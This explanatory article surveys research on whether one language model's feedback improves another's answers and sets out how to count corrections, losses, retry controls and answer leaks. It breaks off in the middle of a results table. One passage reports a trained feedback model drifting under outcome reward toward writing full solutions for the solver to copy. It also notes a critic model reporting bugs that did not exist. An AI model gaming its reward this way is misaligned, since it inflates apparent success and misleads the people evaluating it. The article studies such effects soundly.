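# Whether one language model's feedback improves another's answers, and how to measure the effect without leaking the answers

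## What does it mean for one model's feedback to improve another's answers?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Its first reply to a hard question is often wrong. A common remedy is to have the same model or a different one comment on the reply, and then ask for a new one. Developers use this procedure for mathematics, programming and question answering, and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools. The revised reply is often more accurate than the original, but it is harder to establish whether the comments caused the improvement.

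### The basic loop

Suppose a model is asked what a customer pays for an $80 jacket when a shop takes 25% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. The model adds the two percentages, takes 35% off and answers $52. A second model reads the question and the answer, and comments that the 10% applies to the reduced price. The first model tries again, gets $60 after the first discount, takes 10% off that and answers $54. A grading program compares each answer with the reference answer, $54, and marks $52 wrong and $54 right.

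The model that answers the question and may revise its answer is the solver. The model that comments is the feedback model. The reference answers that the grading program uses make up the answer key. (Research papers also call the two models student and teacher, or actor and critic.) With q for the question, S for the solver and F for the feedback model, the loop has three steps:

a₁ = S(q), then f = F(q, a₁), then a₂ = S(q, a₁, f)

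Some systems skip the feedback and ask the solver to improve on what it wrote, so that a₂ = S(q, a₁). Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) call this direct refinement in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Feedback improves a solver's answers if a₂ is right more often with f in the prompt than without it, as in direct refinement. Comparing a₂ with a₁ does not measure this, because the solver has had a second attempt as well as feedback.

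Actual systems are more complicated than this loop. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026), the solver gets up to ten attempts, and the feedback model comments only after a checking program has found an answer wrong. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), the feedback model advises an agent in the middle of a task, before there is a final answer to mark, and the agent decides when to ask for advice.

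### What the message contains

"Feedback" covers messages that differ a great deal in how much of the work they leave to the solver.

| Kind of message | Example for the jacket question |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "$52 is wrong." |
| Diagnosis | "You added the percentages, but the 10% applies to the reduced price." |
| Hint | "Find the price after one discount before you apply the other." |
| Worked solution | "80 × 0.75 = 60, and 60 × 0.9 = 54." |

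Telling a solver only whether its answer is right conveys very little on an open question like the jacket question, but "wrong" gives away the answer when there are only two options. Whether feedback is a hint or a solution also depends on the task. In one web-research case that Polezhaev and colleagues report, the feedback model advised the agent to return a particular paper title and quoted the title in full. The agent had already retrieved the title, so the useful part of the advice was to stop searching and answer. On the jacket question, feedback that quoted the answer would do all the arithmetic for the solver.

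A model can correctly judge that an answer is wrong without usefully explaining why. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people judge critiques from an earlier benchmark and found that 26% of them were poor even though the attached verdict was right. This is one reason they score a critique by the correction it produces. Saunders and colleagues tested the two abilities separately, with one task in which the model only marks whether an answer is flawed and another in which it names the flaw. They did not find that larger models closed the gap between the two.

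### Who writes it, and what they have seen

With self-feedback, the solver and the feedback model are the same model under different prompts. This needs no second model, but the misconception that led the model to answer $52 may also lead it to accept $52 as correct. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback from another model as cross-model correction. The other model has been trained differently and may be more capable. As the paper points out, an experiment with a different feedback model cannot establish that the solver can correct itself, though it can still test whether the combined system gives better final answers than some alternative.

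Feedback models also differ in whether they have privileged information, meaning any information about the correct answer that the solver does not see. On olympiad mathematics, Cupiał and colleagues give their feedback model no privileged information, the final answer, or the full solution. They use no privileged information as the baseline because smaller models tend to give the solution away when they have it. Privileged information can also be less than an answer, such as a score. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gives its feedback model the attempt's official final score and asks for suggestions "strictly based on" it.

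An experimenter can choose separately which model writes the feedback and what information it sees. A model can comment on its own work with the answer key in its prompt, and a much stronger model can comment without it. Experiments with privileged information, such as the answer key, are reasonable for studying tutoring or producing training data. They provide weaker evidence about deployment, where nobody has the key. Kamoi and colleagues go further and classify self-correction that relies on ground-truth answers as unrealistic and unsuitable for answering any of their research questions.

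### Early results and early doubts

Experiments on this question go back at least to June 2022, when Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise some aspect of a passage, criticise the summaries and revise them. They compared revisions based on a critique with revisions made without one, which they called direct refinement. The critiques appeared to help, but only when the system wrote several and kept the one it scored as most helpful. They doubted that critiques would work better than direct refinement if both used the same amount of computation.

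Two papers from March 2023 made verbal feedback popular. In one of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model answers, comments on its own answer and revises it, with no extra training. Across seven tasks and three models of the time (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), the paper reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. That average needs careful interpretation because several of the tasks had no answer key and were scored largely by human raters or GPT-4 choosing between two texts. On mathematics, which had a key, the gains were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attributed these small gains to the models' failure to notice errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to 5 points or more, which suggests that the models had mainly lacked information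 about whether their answers were correct.

The same paper contains a small test of whether the wording of the feedback matters. On a task of making programs faster, ChatGPT optimised 23.9% of programs at the first attempt. This rose to 24.8% when it revised with no feedback, 26.0% with a generic message like "improve the efficiency of the code", and 27.5% with specific feedback. Specific feedback did best, but making the feedback specific added only 1.5 of the 3.6 points gained. Revising without feedback added 0.9, and the generic message added another 1.2.

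In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a short reflection after each failed trial and kept it in memory for the next one. The paper's best-known result is 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, where the previous best was GPT-4's 80%. It also reports a 20-point gain on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HotPotQA, a program checked each answer against the answer key, and the agent received the result before retrying the questions it had failed. A user without the key could not have given the agent that information.

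That verdict alone doesn't seem to explain the whole HotPotQA gain, however. Agents without reflections solved none of their failed questions on later trials, and adding the written reflection improved accuracy by 8 points over showing the agent only its most recent attempt. Both comparisons used 100 questions, so the 8 points represent about eight questions.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) split the repair of faulty programs into separate steps so that they could change the feedback model without changing the solver. Self-repair often had only a small advantage, and sometimes none, over using the same budget to generate new programs. But when a stronger model explained the errors, repair beat both generating new programs and ordinary self-repair at every budget they tried. Replacing GPT-4's own explanations with those of human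 programmers raised the share of its repairs that passed the tests from 33.3% to 52.6%. This is probably the best early evidence that the content of feedback can matter, since GPT-4 still made the repairs and only the explanations changed.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that reported gains on reasoning tasks depended on answer labels and vanished without them. In June 2024, Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field and found no study in which a model corrected itself using only prompted feedback from a language model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as from a program that runs code. These findings concern models that are now old, but in 2026 Cupiał and colleagues, with thirteen newer models, still found it necessary to separate the effect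 of useful feedback from the effects of repeated attempts, format correction and extra computation.

### Why the cause matters

The question matters to agent developers partly because of cost. Coding agents revise after failed tests and assistants revise after a user's correction, and a developer can add a feedback model to either. If answers improve because the solver tries again, the developer could drop the feedback model and pay for more attempts. If they improve because of the advice, a better feedback model is worth having, and so is a solver that uses the advice better.

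The cause of an improvement matters more once developers train the feedback model, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward. Polezhaev and colleagues reward their feedback model according to whether the agent it advises goes on to succeed. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, a small trained feedback model raised a small agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%. The untrained version raised the same agent's rate to only 23.3%. With either version, the agent could request feedback up to three times per task and decided when to do so, so the difference came from something in the trained model's comments, not just from having a feedback model available.

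On mathematics, however, the same reward led the feedback model to increasingly write out solutions for the solver to follow after a few hundred training steps. Polezhaev and colleagues explain that this should be expected, because a correct solution that the solver always copies gets the maximum reward, while advice that leaves any work to the solver leaves some chance of failure. In the extreme case, the feedback model solves the problem and the solver only copies the solution. Accuracy rises, which may satisfy a user who only wants right answers, but this isn't evidence that the feedback model can guide anyone. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) makes the general point that "final response quality does not establish that the critique caused the gain". Its training method rewards a comment only if it identifies a real weakness, the solver acts on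 it, and the answer improves in that respect.

There is also a safety motive, which is older than most of this work. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their output, and people will find that output harder to judge as models grow more capable. One proposal is to give the judges critiques written by a model. In 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. When a writer had deliberately planted a flaw, people with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them.

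*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

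In these studies a person reads the critique, so they do not show that a solver could use it. A solver's improvement also does not show that the critique would help a human judge, because the message may help the solver only by prompting another try, while the judge needs to learn what is wrong with the answer. Someone who takes a solver's improvement as proof that a model writes good critiques could end up trusting an overseer that cannot find errors.

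### Four rival explanations

When accuracy rises after feedback, the advice may be responsible, but so may any of the following:

- A solver that gets the jacket question right on some tries and wrong on others can reach $54 on another attempt, whatever the message contained.
- If feedback arrives only after wrong answers, its arrival is a correctness signal, meaning information that the earlier answer was right or wrong, and the solver has reason to change its answer before it uses any of the advice.
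- The solver may have worked out $54 the first time and written it in a form that the grading program could not read, in which case the revision repaired only the format.
- A feedback model that has seen the answer key may let "$54" through in its message, and this answer leak lets the solver score without solving anything.

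## How are corrections and losses counted?

When a solver answers a second time, it can correct a wrong answer or lose a right one. Comparing accuracy before and after gives only the net change. If a solver gets 5 more questions right than before, it may have corrected 5 answers and lost none, or corrected 40 and lost 35. In the second case, the solver needs a way to protect its right answers more than it needs better advice, but a developer who sees only the totals can't tell which case occurred.

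### The two-by-two table

To separate corrections from losses, an experimenter marks the first and second answer to every question by the same rule and sorts the questions into four cells. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, receives feedback on all 100 answers and answers again:

| | Second answer right | Second answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 57 | 3 | 60 |
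| First answer wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after the second turn, here 8 of 40, or 20%. The correct-to-error rate, g, is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after the second turn, here 3 of 60, or 5%. Papers also report these counts as shares of all questions, here 8% and 3%. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), models revised their own answers with no outside information. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, which is 3.3% of the 1,319 questions but 19.1% of the answers that were initially right.

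If p is the accuracy of the first answers, a share 1 − p of the questions starts out wrong. The solver corrects a fraction c of those, which adds (1 − p)c to its accuracy. A share p starts out right and the solver loses a fraction g of it, which subtracts pg. So

net gain = (1 − p)c − pg

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.05, the rise from 60% to 65%. The formula holds exactly for any set of questions where the answers before and after feedback have both been marked, regardless of why an answer changed.

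The count requires both marks to measure the same thing. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives a case where they don't, in which a second model only judges whether an answer is right. The first mark records whether the answer is right, and the second records the judge's opinion of it. A wrong answer that the judge accepted would go into the table as a correction.

### The break-even correction rate

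Accuracy stays where it was when (1 − p)c = pg, which gives

c = g · p/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right first answers for each wrong one. It is 3 when first accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. A solver that spoils 2% of its right answers must therefore correct 6% of its wrong ones to break even when first accuracy is 75%, and 38% when it is 95%. At 95%, a solver that spoils more than 1 in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it corrects every mistake.

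Zhang's counts include a neat demonstration. BoolQ, the second test in the table below, consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

| Model and test | First accuracy | c | g | c needed to break even | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 45.6% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 8.6% | +1.7 |

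The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate of the larger one, but still gained 25.5 points because it had few right answers to lose. Olmo corrected a much smaller share of its errors than the larger Llama did, but still had a net gain because it kept its right answers.

The first accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low, though. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured 71.0% on GSM8K for Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same size. Many of the 381 corrections behind Zhang's 25.5 points may have repaired answers that were cut short or hard to read rather than faulty arithmetic, and the four cells don't distinguish between these kinds of repair.

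How much a model's accuracy changes when it revises its answers depends on its starting accuracy as well as on how often it corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones. Yang and colleagues asked eleven models each question a second time, without outside feedback. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama 3 corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.3% of its right ones, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% and spoiled 3.2%. If the starting accuracies were swapped in the formula and these rates stayed the same, GPT-4 Turbo would gain 4.7 points and Llama 3 would lose 4.9.

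That swap is only arithmetic, since the rates would probably change if the starting accuracy did. A stronger solver's remaining errors tend to be on harder questions. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), GPT-4 tried to correct wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems. It corrected 217 of its own 2,696 wrong solutions (8.0%), 26.9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, and 37.5% of those by LLaMA-2-70B, a weaker open model. The paper suggests question difficulty as one explanation, which seems likely. A correction rate depends on which errors the solver has left, so it is a poor basis for ranking solvers that started with different errors.

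### Two models and 500 arithmetic problems

Reitich's main experiment gave the same 500 arithmetic problems to two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model attempted every problem alone, then again with the other's worked solution in the prompt.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| First accuracy | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) |
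| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |
| Second accuracy | 67.4% | 85.2% |
| c needed to break even | 141% | 3.1% |

Llama 3.2 lost 16.4 points when given Mistral's solutions, even though they helped it on nearly two in five of the problems it had got wrong. Counting only those problems would make the help look like a success. But the break-even rate was above 100%, which means that even correcting every wrong answer would not have made up for the 114 right answers that were spoiled. Mistral gained 50.6 points when given Llama 3.2's solutions.

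The counts cannot show whether Mistral learned from Llama 3.2 or copied its answers. The message was a whole worked solution, so Mistral could have copied the last line. If it had copied every answer, it would have scored about 83.8%, Llama 3.2's own accuracy, and it actually scored 85.2%. That result is consistent with near-total copying, but also with Mistral following the method and doing the calculations itself. Llama 3.2 certainly did not copy every answer from Mistral, because that would have lowered its score to about 34.6%.

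The rates also change with the message. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only the task and its program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material from Mistral. The solver, programs, core instruction and tests were the same both times, so the added text caused the rise in g from 7.8% to 28.0%. Because every program already passed, the experiment measured only losses. The same text might have repaired enough failing programs to outweigh them.

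### What published totals hide

Most papers report accuracy before and after revision, but not how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review and revise its own answers to 200 GSM8K questions, and its score fell from 191 right to 183. Reitich worked out which numbers of corrections and losses are consistent with those totals. Losses must exceed corrections by 8, and only 9 answers were wrong to begin with. GPT-4 may have corrected none of the 9 and spoiled 8 right answers, or corrected all 9 and spoiled 17, or anything in between. The correct-to-error rate therefore lies between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Accuracy fell in every case, so the reanalysis does not change the conclusion of Huang and colleagues.

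Overall accuracy is more informative when the drop is large. After one round of self-correction, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Even if it corrected no wrong answers, it must have changed almost half of its right answers to wrong ones. When the drop is small, many answers may still have changed. After two rounds on GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy had fallen by 1.2 points, but Huang and colleagues found that it had kept its first answer only 74.7% of the time.

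Sometimes the procedure determines the value of a cell. In another condition, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising answers that were already right. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 195, and since it could not lose any, it must have corrected 4 of the 9 wrong ones. The same reasoning applies to any experiment that gives feedback only after a wrong answer, as Cupiał and colleagues do. No right answers can be lost, so g is zero and the net gain is (1 − p)c, which cannot be negative. Such an experiment can compare kinds of feedback on wrong answers, but it provides no evidence about what happens to right answers when a feedback model without the key comments on those too.

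### Other names for the two rates

Researchers have defined these rates independently several times, and not only for language models. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use them to decide whether a model should keep revising. Parmentier and Lamine (2015), in *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory*, apply them to physics students who take the same test before and after a course.

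| Source | Name for c | Name for g |
|---|---|---|
| Reitich | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
| Zhang | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
| Liu and Meng | Error correction rate | Error introduction rate |
| Yang and colleagues | Critique score | 1 − confidence level |
| Parmentier and Lamine | Gain | Loss |

Yang and colleagues use "confidence level" to mean the share of right answers that the model keeps, which equals 1 − g. The term does not refer to how confident the model sounds or to confidence intervals. "Gain" can also mislead, because in physics education it can mean either the plain rise in score, c, or the normalized gain described below.

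Yang and colleagues found that prompts tend to raise or lower both rates together. When they asked Llama 3 8B the GSM8K questions again, the correction rate c was 44.9% and the loss rate g was 8.3%, which the formula converts to a gain of 7.1 points. The prompt "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again" raised c only to 47.9% but g to 22.3%, for a loss of 1.9 points. Telling the model that its answer was probably correct lowered c to 32.9% and g to 6.5%, for a gain of 4.9 points. Judged by correction rate alone, the "Are you sure?" prompt would have looked best, though it was the only one of the three that reduced accuracy. The trade-off can be avoided. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model both to keep right answers and to fix wrong ones, it did better on both rates on GSM8K than a model they trained in the usual way.

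They also propose a single score for comparing models that start at different accuracies. It assumes that the correction rate, c, is no higher than first accuracy, p, and that the share of right answers the solver keeps is no lower than p. Second accuracy must then lie between p² and 2p − p², and the score is its position in that range, with 0.5 meaning no change. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.38. The assumption is reasonable for a model that revises alone, but it fails when a stronger model helps. Mistral, with Llama 3.2's solutions in its prompt, had a first accuracy of 34.6% and a correction rate of 80.4%. Its score would be about 1.6, above the intended maximum of 1.

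The physics work contains a warning for anyone who wants to treat c as a measure of feedback. Both rates are above zero when students simply take the same test again. Parmentier and Lamine cite a retest within one week, with an average score of 47%, in which 18% of wrong answers became right and 20% of right answers became wrong. A solver that samples its answers at random behaves in a similar way, so an experimenter needs both rates from a retry control too. If the control starts from the same first answers, with c₀ and g₀ as its rates, then

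feedback-specific gain = (1 − p)(c − c₀) − p(g − g₀)

Feedback can thus be worth having because it corrects more errors than a plain retry or because it spoils fewer right answers.

### Normalized gain

Five points are harder to gain at 90% than at 40%. Physics teachers face this problem when they compare classes that start at different levels. Many of them use normalized gain, which Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* defines as the actual gain divided by the largest possible gain. A class that goes from 44% to 63% has gained 19 of a possible 56 points, for a normalized gain of 0.34. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) recounts that in Hake's survey, 48 courses with interactive teaching averaged about two standard deviations higher on this measure than 14 traditional ones.

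Dividing the formula for net gain by 1 − p shows what the measure contains:

normalized gain = c − g · p/(1 − p)

Normalized gain is the correction rate minus the break-even correction rate. In the 100-question example, it is 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125. This figure doesn't show that the solver corrected 20% of its errors and made three new ones. Normalized gain equals the correction rate only when there are no losses, so the common reading of it as the share of errors that a method removed is wrong whenever there are losses. Parmentier and Lamine reach the same conclusion from a model of test-taking.

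Normalized gain can also be extreme or undefined when the first score is perfect or close to it. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a study of AI peers that help students with physics misconceptions, notes that a student who starts with a perfect score and then slips has a normalized gain of minus infinity. If the student is perfect both times, the measure is undefined. GPT-4's fall from 191 to 183 gives −0.89, although it lost only 4 percentage points. The change is divided by the 9 answers that were wrong at first, so each question moves the result by 0.11. Strong solvers on easy tests often start with so few wrong answers, and for them the four counts are safer to report.

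### Repeated rounds

If c and g stay the same in every round, the table also predicts where repeated revision leads. With pₜ as the accuracy after round t,

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − g) + (1 − pₜ)c

If each round of feedback corrects a fraction c of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction g of the right ones, accuracy p stops changing when losses equal corrections, pg = (1 − p)c. This gives a long-run accuracy of c/(c + g), which is 80% when c = 0.20 and g = 0.05. A solver that starts at 60% rises to 65%, then 68.75%, then 71.6%, closing a quarter of the remaining gap each round because c + g = 0.25. A solver that starts at 95% falls towards the same 80%. Another round therefore helps only if accuracy is below c/(c + g).

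Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the rates in one round of asking again and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. For Llama 3 8B, the predictions closely followed the measured curves. Its accuracy converged on the same final value when they artificially set the starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%. They call this limit an upper bound, but it is one only for a solver that starts below it. The GSM8K rates that the same group had measured for GPT-4 Turbo give a limit of about 88%, below its starting accuracy of 93.6%.

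Small loss rates add up over rounds. Liu and Meng report that GPT-4o-mini lost 6.2 points with an error introduction rate of just 2%. One round at that rate can lower accuracy by at most 2 points, so the rest of the loss must have built up over repeated rounds. When the prompt told the model to verify its answer first, the rate fell to 0% and the loss became a gain of 0.2 points. The gain was small because accuracy rises only when wrong answers are corrected.

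The prediction assumes constant rates, but there are good reasons to expect them to change. Suppose that 100 answers are wrong, and that the solver has a 40% chance of correcting each of 50 of them in any round but can never correct the other 50. With no losses, it corrects 20 of 100 in the first round, or 20%. In the second it corrects 12 of the remaining 80, or 15%, and the rate keeps falling. At a constant rate, the solver would eventually correct all 100 answers, but here it can correct only 50. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, perhaps because it kept getting easy questions wrong again after answering them correctly. Their derivation also assumes that the solver sees only its latest answer. If it sees the whole exchange, or if the feedback model reveals more with each failure, there is no reason to expect the rates to stay the same from round to round.

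Predicting the combined result of different steps is even harder. Reitich had Mistral answer alone, then answer again with Llama 3.2's solution. A third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Multiplying the rates of the two steps predicts the overall result only if answers that are right after the first step are equally likely to stay right after the second, whether Mistral had them right from the start or only after help. Within each sample of problems, predicted and actual rates differed by 0.02 to 0.06 on average, and by as much as 0.13 for one type of problem.

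### Do rates from one sample predict another?

A developer would like to measure c and g once and use them to predict how feedback will affect accuracy on new questions. Reitich tested this on three sets of 500 generated arithmetic problems, with 100 problems per set at each of five levels of nesting. Reitich used the rates from two sets and the accuracy of the first answers on the third set to predict the accuracy of the second answers on that set. When Mistral received Llama 3.2's solutions, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

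That figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because errors at different levels of nesting partly cancelled out. When Reitich changed the mix so that all the problems came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points, but the error at the worst level in each set still averaged 9.9 points. Separate rates also mean that each estimate is based on fewer answers, which is a particular problem for c when the solver gets few questions wrong.

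Even rough rates can be good enough for deciding whether to show one model another's solutions. When Llama 3.2 received help from Mistral, the rates from two sets predicted a loss at every level of nesting in the third. That prediction was a reason to withhold Mistral's solutions, and doing so kept Llama 3.2's average accuracy at 84.9% instead of 64.9%.

Real questions are not labeled with their level of nesting, so Reitich tried six visible features, such as question length, in a GSM8K experiment where Qwen 2.5 chose between two of Llama 3.2's answers. The number of sentences best separated the questions where Qwen's choice helped from those where it hurt. Letting Qwen choose raised accuracy on questions of up to five sentences and lowered it by about 2 points on longer ones. Only 134 questions had more than five sentences, and Reitich picked sentence count after seeing how all six features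 performed on the same data, so the pattern may well not hold on new questions.

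## How much of the gain comes from answering a second time?

Suppose a solver always gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets another 40 right half the time, and never gets the last 20 right. It will score about 60, which is the first 40 plus about half of the second 40. If an experimenter asks all 100 questions again, without giving feedback or showing the earlier answers, the solver will again score about 60, but about 10 answers will have changed from right to wrong and about 10 from wrong to right.

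Suppose the experimenter repeats only the 40 questions that the solver got wrong. About 10 answers become right and no right answer can become wrong, so the score rises to about 70 without any feedback. Another round on the remaining wrong answers brings it to about 75, and further rounds bring it close to 80.

### Regression to the mean

The rise from 60 to 70 is an example of regression to the mean. A group selected for bad results on one measurement tends to do better on the next, because some of its members were there through bad luck. Of the 40 questions the solver got wrong, it has an even chance of answering 20 correctly and no chance on the rest, so its average chance is 25%. It scored zero on them the first time only because the experimenter picked the questions it had got wrong. Its average chance on the 60 questions it got right is 83%, so answering those again tends to lower the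 score.

If pᵢ is the solver's chance of getting question i right on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

expected corrections = Σ (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ = expected losses

When the solver answers every question again, the wrong answers it corrects are offset by the right answers it loses. If it retries only the questions it got wrong, it has no right answers to lose, so every correction counts as gain. This gain is largest, at 25 percentage points, when the solver has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and it is zero when the solver always gives the same answers.

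Trying again can help even after many failures. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) collected 290 cases in which a small model had failed a programming task eight times. With four more attempts at each and nothing added to the prompt, the model solved 26 of them.

If an experimenter uses the answer key to send back only wrong answers, the retry itself reveals to the solver that its first answer was wrong. This selection also hides any right answers that the solver would have changed to wrong ones. In the example, a plain retry of every question would make 10 of the 60 right answers wrong, or 17%.

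This design is less artificial in programming, where developers often have tests and can keep any program that passes. But they can also use those tests to pick a passing program from several unguided attempts, so feedback is only worth having if it does better than those attempts. Cupiał and colleagues include unguided retries in their experiments for this reason.

### What "wrong" tells the solver

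Telling a solver that its answer is wrong reveals the correct answer to a yes/no question. On a four-option question, it rules out only one option, which raises the chance of a correct random guess from 1/4 to 1/3. A solver that guesses at random on a four-option test scores 25%. If it guesses again among all four options on the questions it got wrong, its score rises to about 44%. If it avoids the option already rejected, its score rises to 50%. On a two-option test, the score rises from 50% to 75% if the solver guesses again between both options, and to 100% if it avoids the rejected one.

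Elimination can matter on open questions too. Say the solver gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer with probability q. If it learns that this answer is wrong, avoids it and otherwise keeps its preferences, its chance of being right becomes

p / (1 − q)

Suppose the solver answers the jacket question from the first section with $54, the correct amount, 50% of the time, with $52 40% of the time, and with something else 10% of the time. After a first answer of $52, a blind retry has a 50% chance of success. A retry after "wrong" has an 83% chance, because ruling out $52 removes most of the solver's wrong answers. If its wrong answers were scattered over dozens of amounts, "wrong" would barely help. The verdict therefore helps most when the solver keeps making the same mistake, provided it avoids the rejected answer.

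*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) measured how much models gain from being told only that their answer was wrong. It tested eight small models on arithmetic and reasoning questions, some multiple-choice and some with only two possible answers. After a wrong answer, the model saw the correct one, wrote itself a hint that was not supposed to reveal it, and tried the question again with the hint. This raised accuracy by 4.4 points on average. Telling the models only that they were wrong raised it by 2.45 points, more than half as much. The hints therefore added about 2 points, even though the model had seen the correct answer when it wrote them.

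### Controls for the second attempt

In a retry control, the solver answers again without informative feedback. Several versions of this control exist, and each rules out a different explanation for the gain. Each kind of second turn in the table adds something to the one above it.

| Second turn | What the solver sees | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | The question alone | Another draw |
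| Neutral review | Also its first answer and a request to check it | Sight of the old answer and a chance to reconsider |
| Bare "wrong" | Also a verdict | The correctness signal |
| Placebo feedback | Also a message that looks like feedback but has no information about this error | The length, layout and tone of feedback |
| Real feedback | A comment on the actual error in place of the placebo | Information about the error |

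The difference between real and placebo feedback is the best estimate of how much the information in the feedback contributes. A developer deciding whether to use feedback also needs to compare it with a fresh sample. Moving from one row of the table to the next can lower accuracy, so feedback can beat a placebo and still do worse than asking the model again.

A request to find the problems in an answer implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues also tried a more neutral prompt, which told the model to assume its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". They suspected that merely asking for a correction pushed models towards a different option on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are often somewhat relevant to the question.

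Placebos are also difficult to design. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a model writes inputs for testing software and receives feedback on which faults each earlier input detected. The placebo keeps the template, the number of rounds and the amount of history, but randomly changes which faults are paired with which inputs. It closely matches the real feedback because it removes only the link between each input and its result.

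A less careful placebo can still include the content it is meant to leave out. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. One of its placebos showed the failure of a different call, but the two calls shared most of their text, so the placebo could also prompt copying. A mismatched message can also make the solver's answer worse by leading it to try to fix an error that isn't there, which would make real feedback look good by comparison even if it were useless.

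Experimenters also have to decide whether to give every condition the same number of attempts or the same number of tokens, the units of text that models read and write. If a comment is as long as an answer, one round of feedback and revision uses as many tokens as two fresh answers. In the 100-question example, two blind retries of the wrong answers bring the score to 75, so feedback that brought it to 72 would do better than blind retrying under equal attempts but worse under equal tokens. Equal attempts are appropriate for finding out whether a feedback message helps, and equal tokens for deciding whether it is worth the extra text. A fair token count includes what the feedback model writes and the longer prompts the solver reads.

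### Verma's test of self-repair

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reports one of the clearest comparisons of this kind. It tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model attempted all 378 short Python tasks in the MBPP+ test set once, then retried each task it had failed up to eight times, stopping as soon as a program passed.

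Verma compared four kinds of retry:

- a fresh sample, with nothing added to the original prompt
- the failed program with a notice that it was incorrect
- the failed program with the actual test output, meaning the failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned
- the failed program and test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting (reflection)

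The notice that Verma calls a placebo matches the bare "wrong" in the table above. The retries used some randomness, because a model that always picks its most likely next token would have returned the same failed program every time, making the fresh samples useless as a control.

| Model size | First attempt | Fresh samples | Bare "wrong" | Test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
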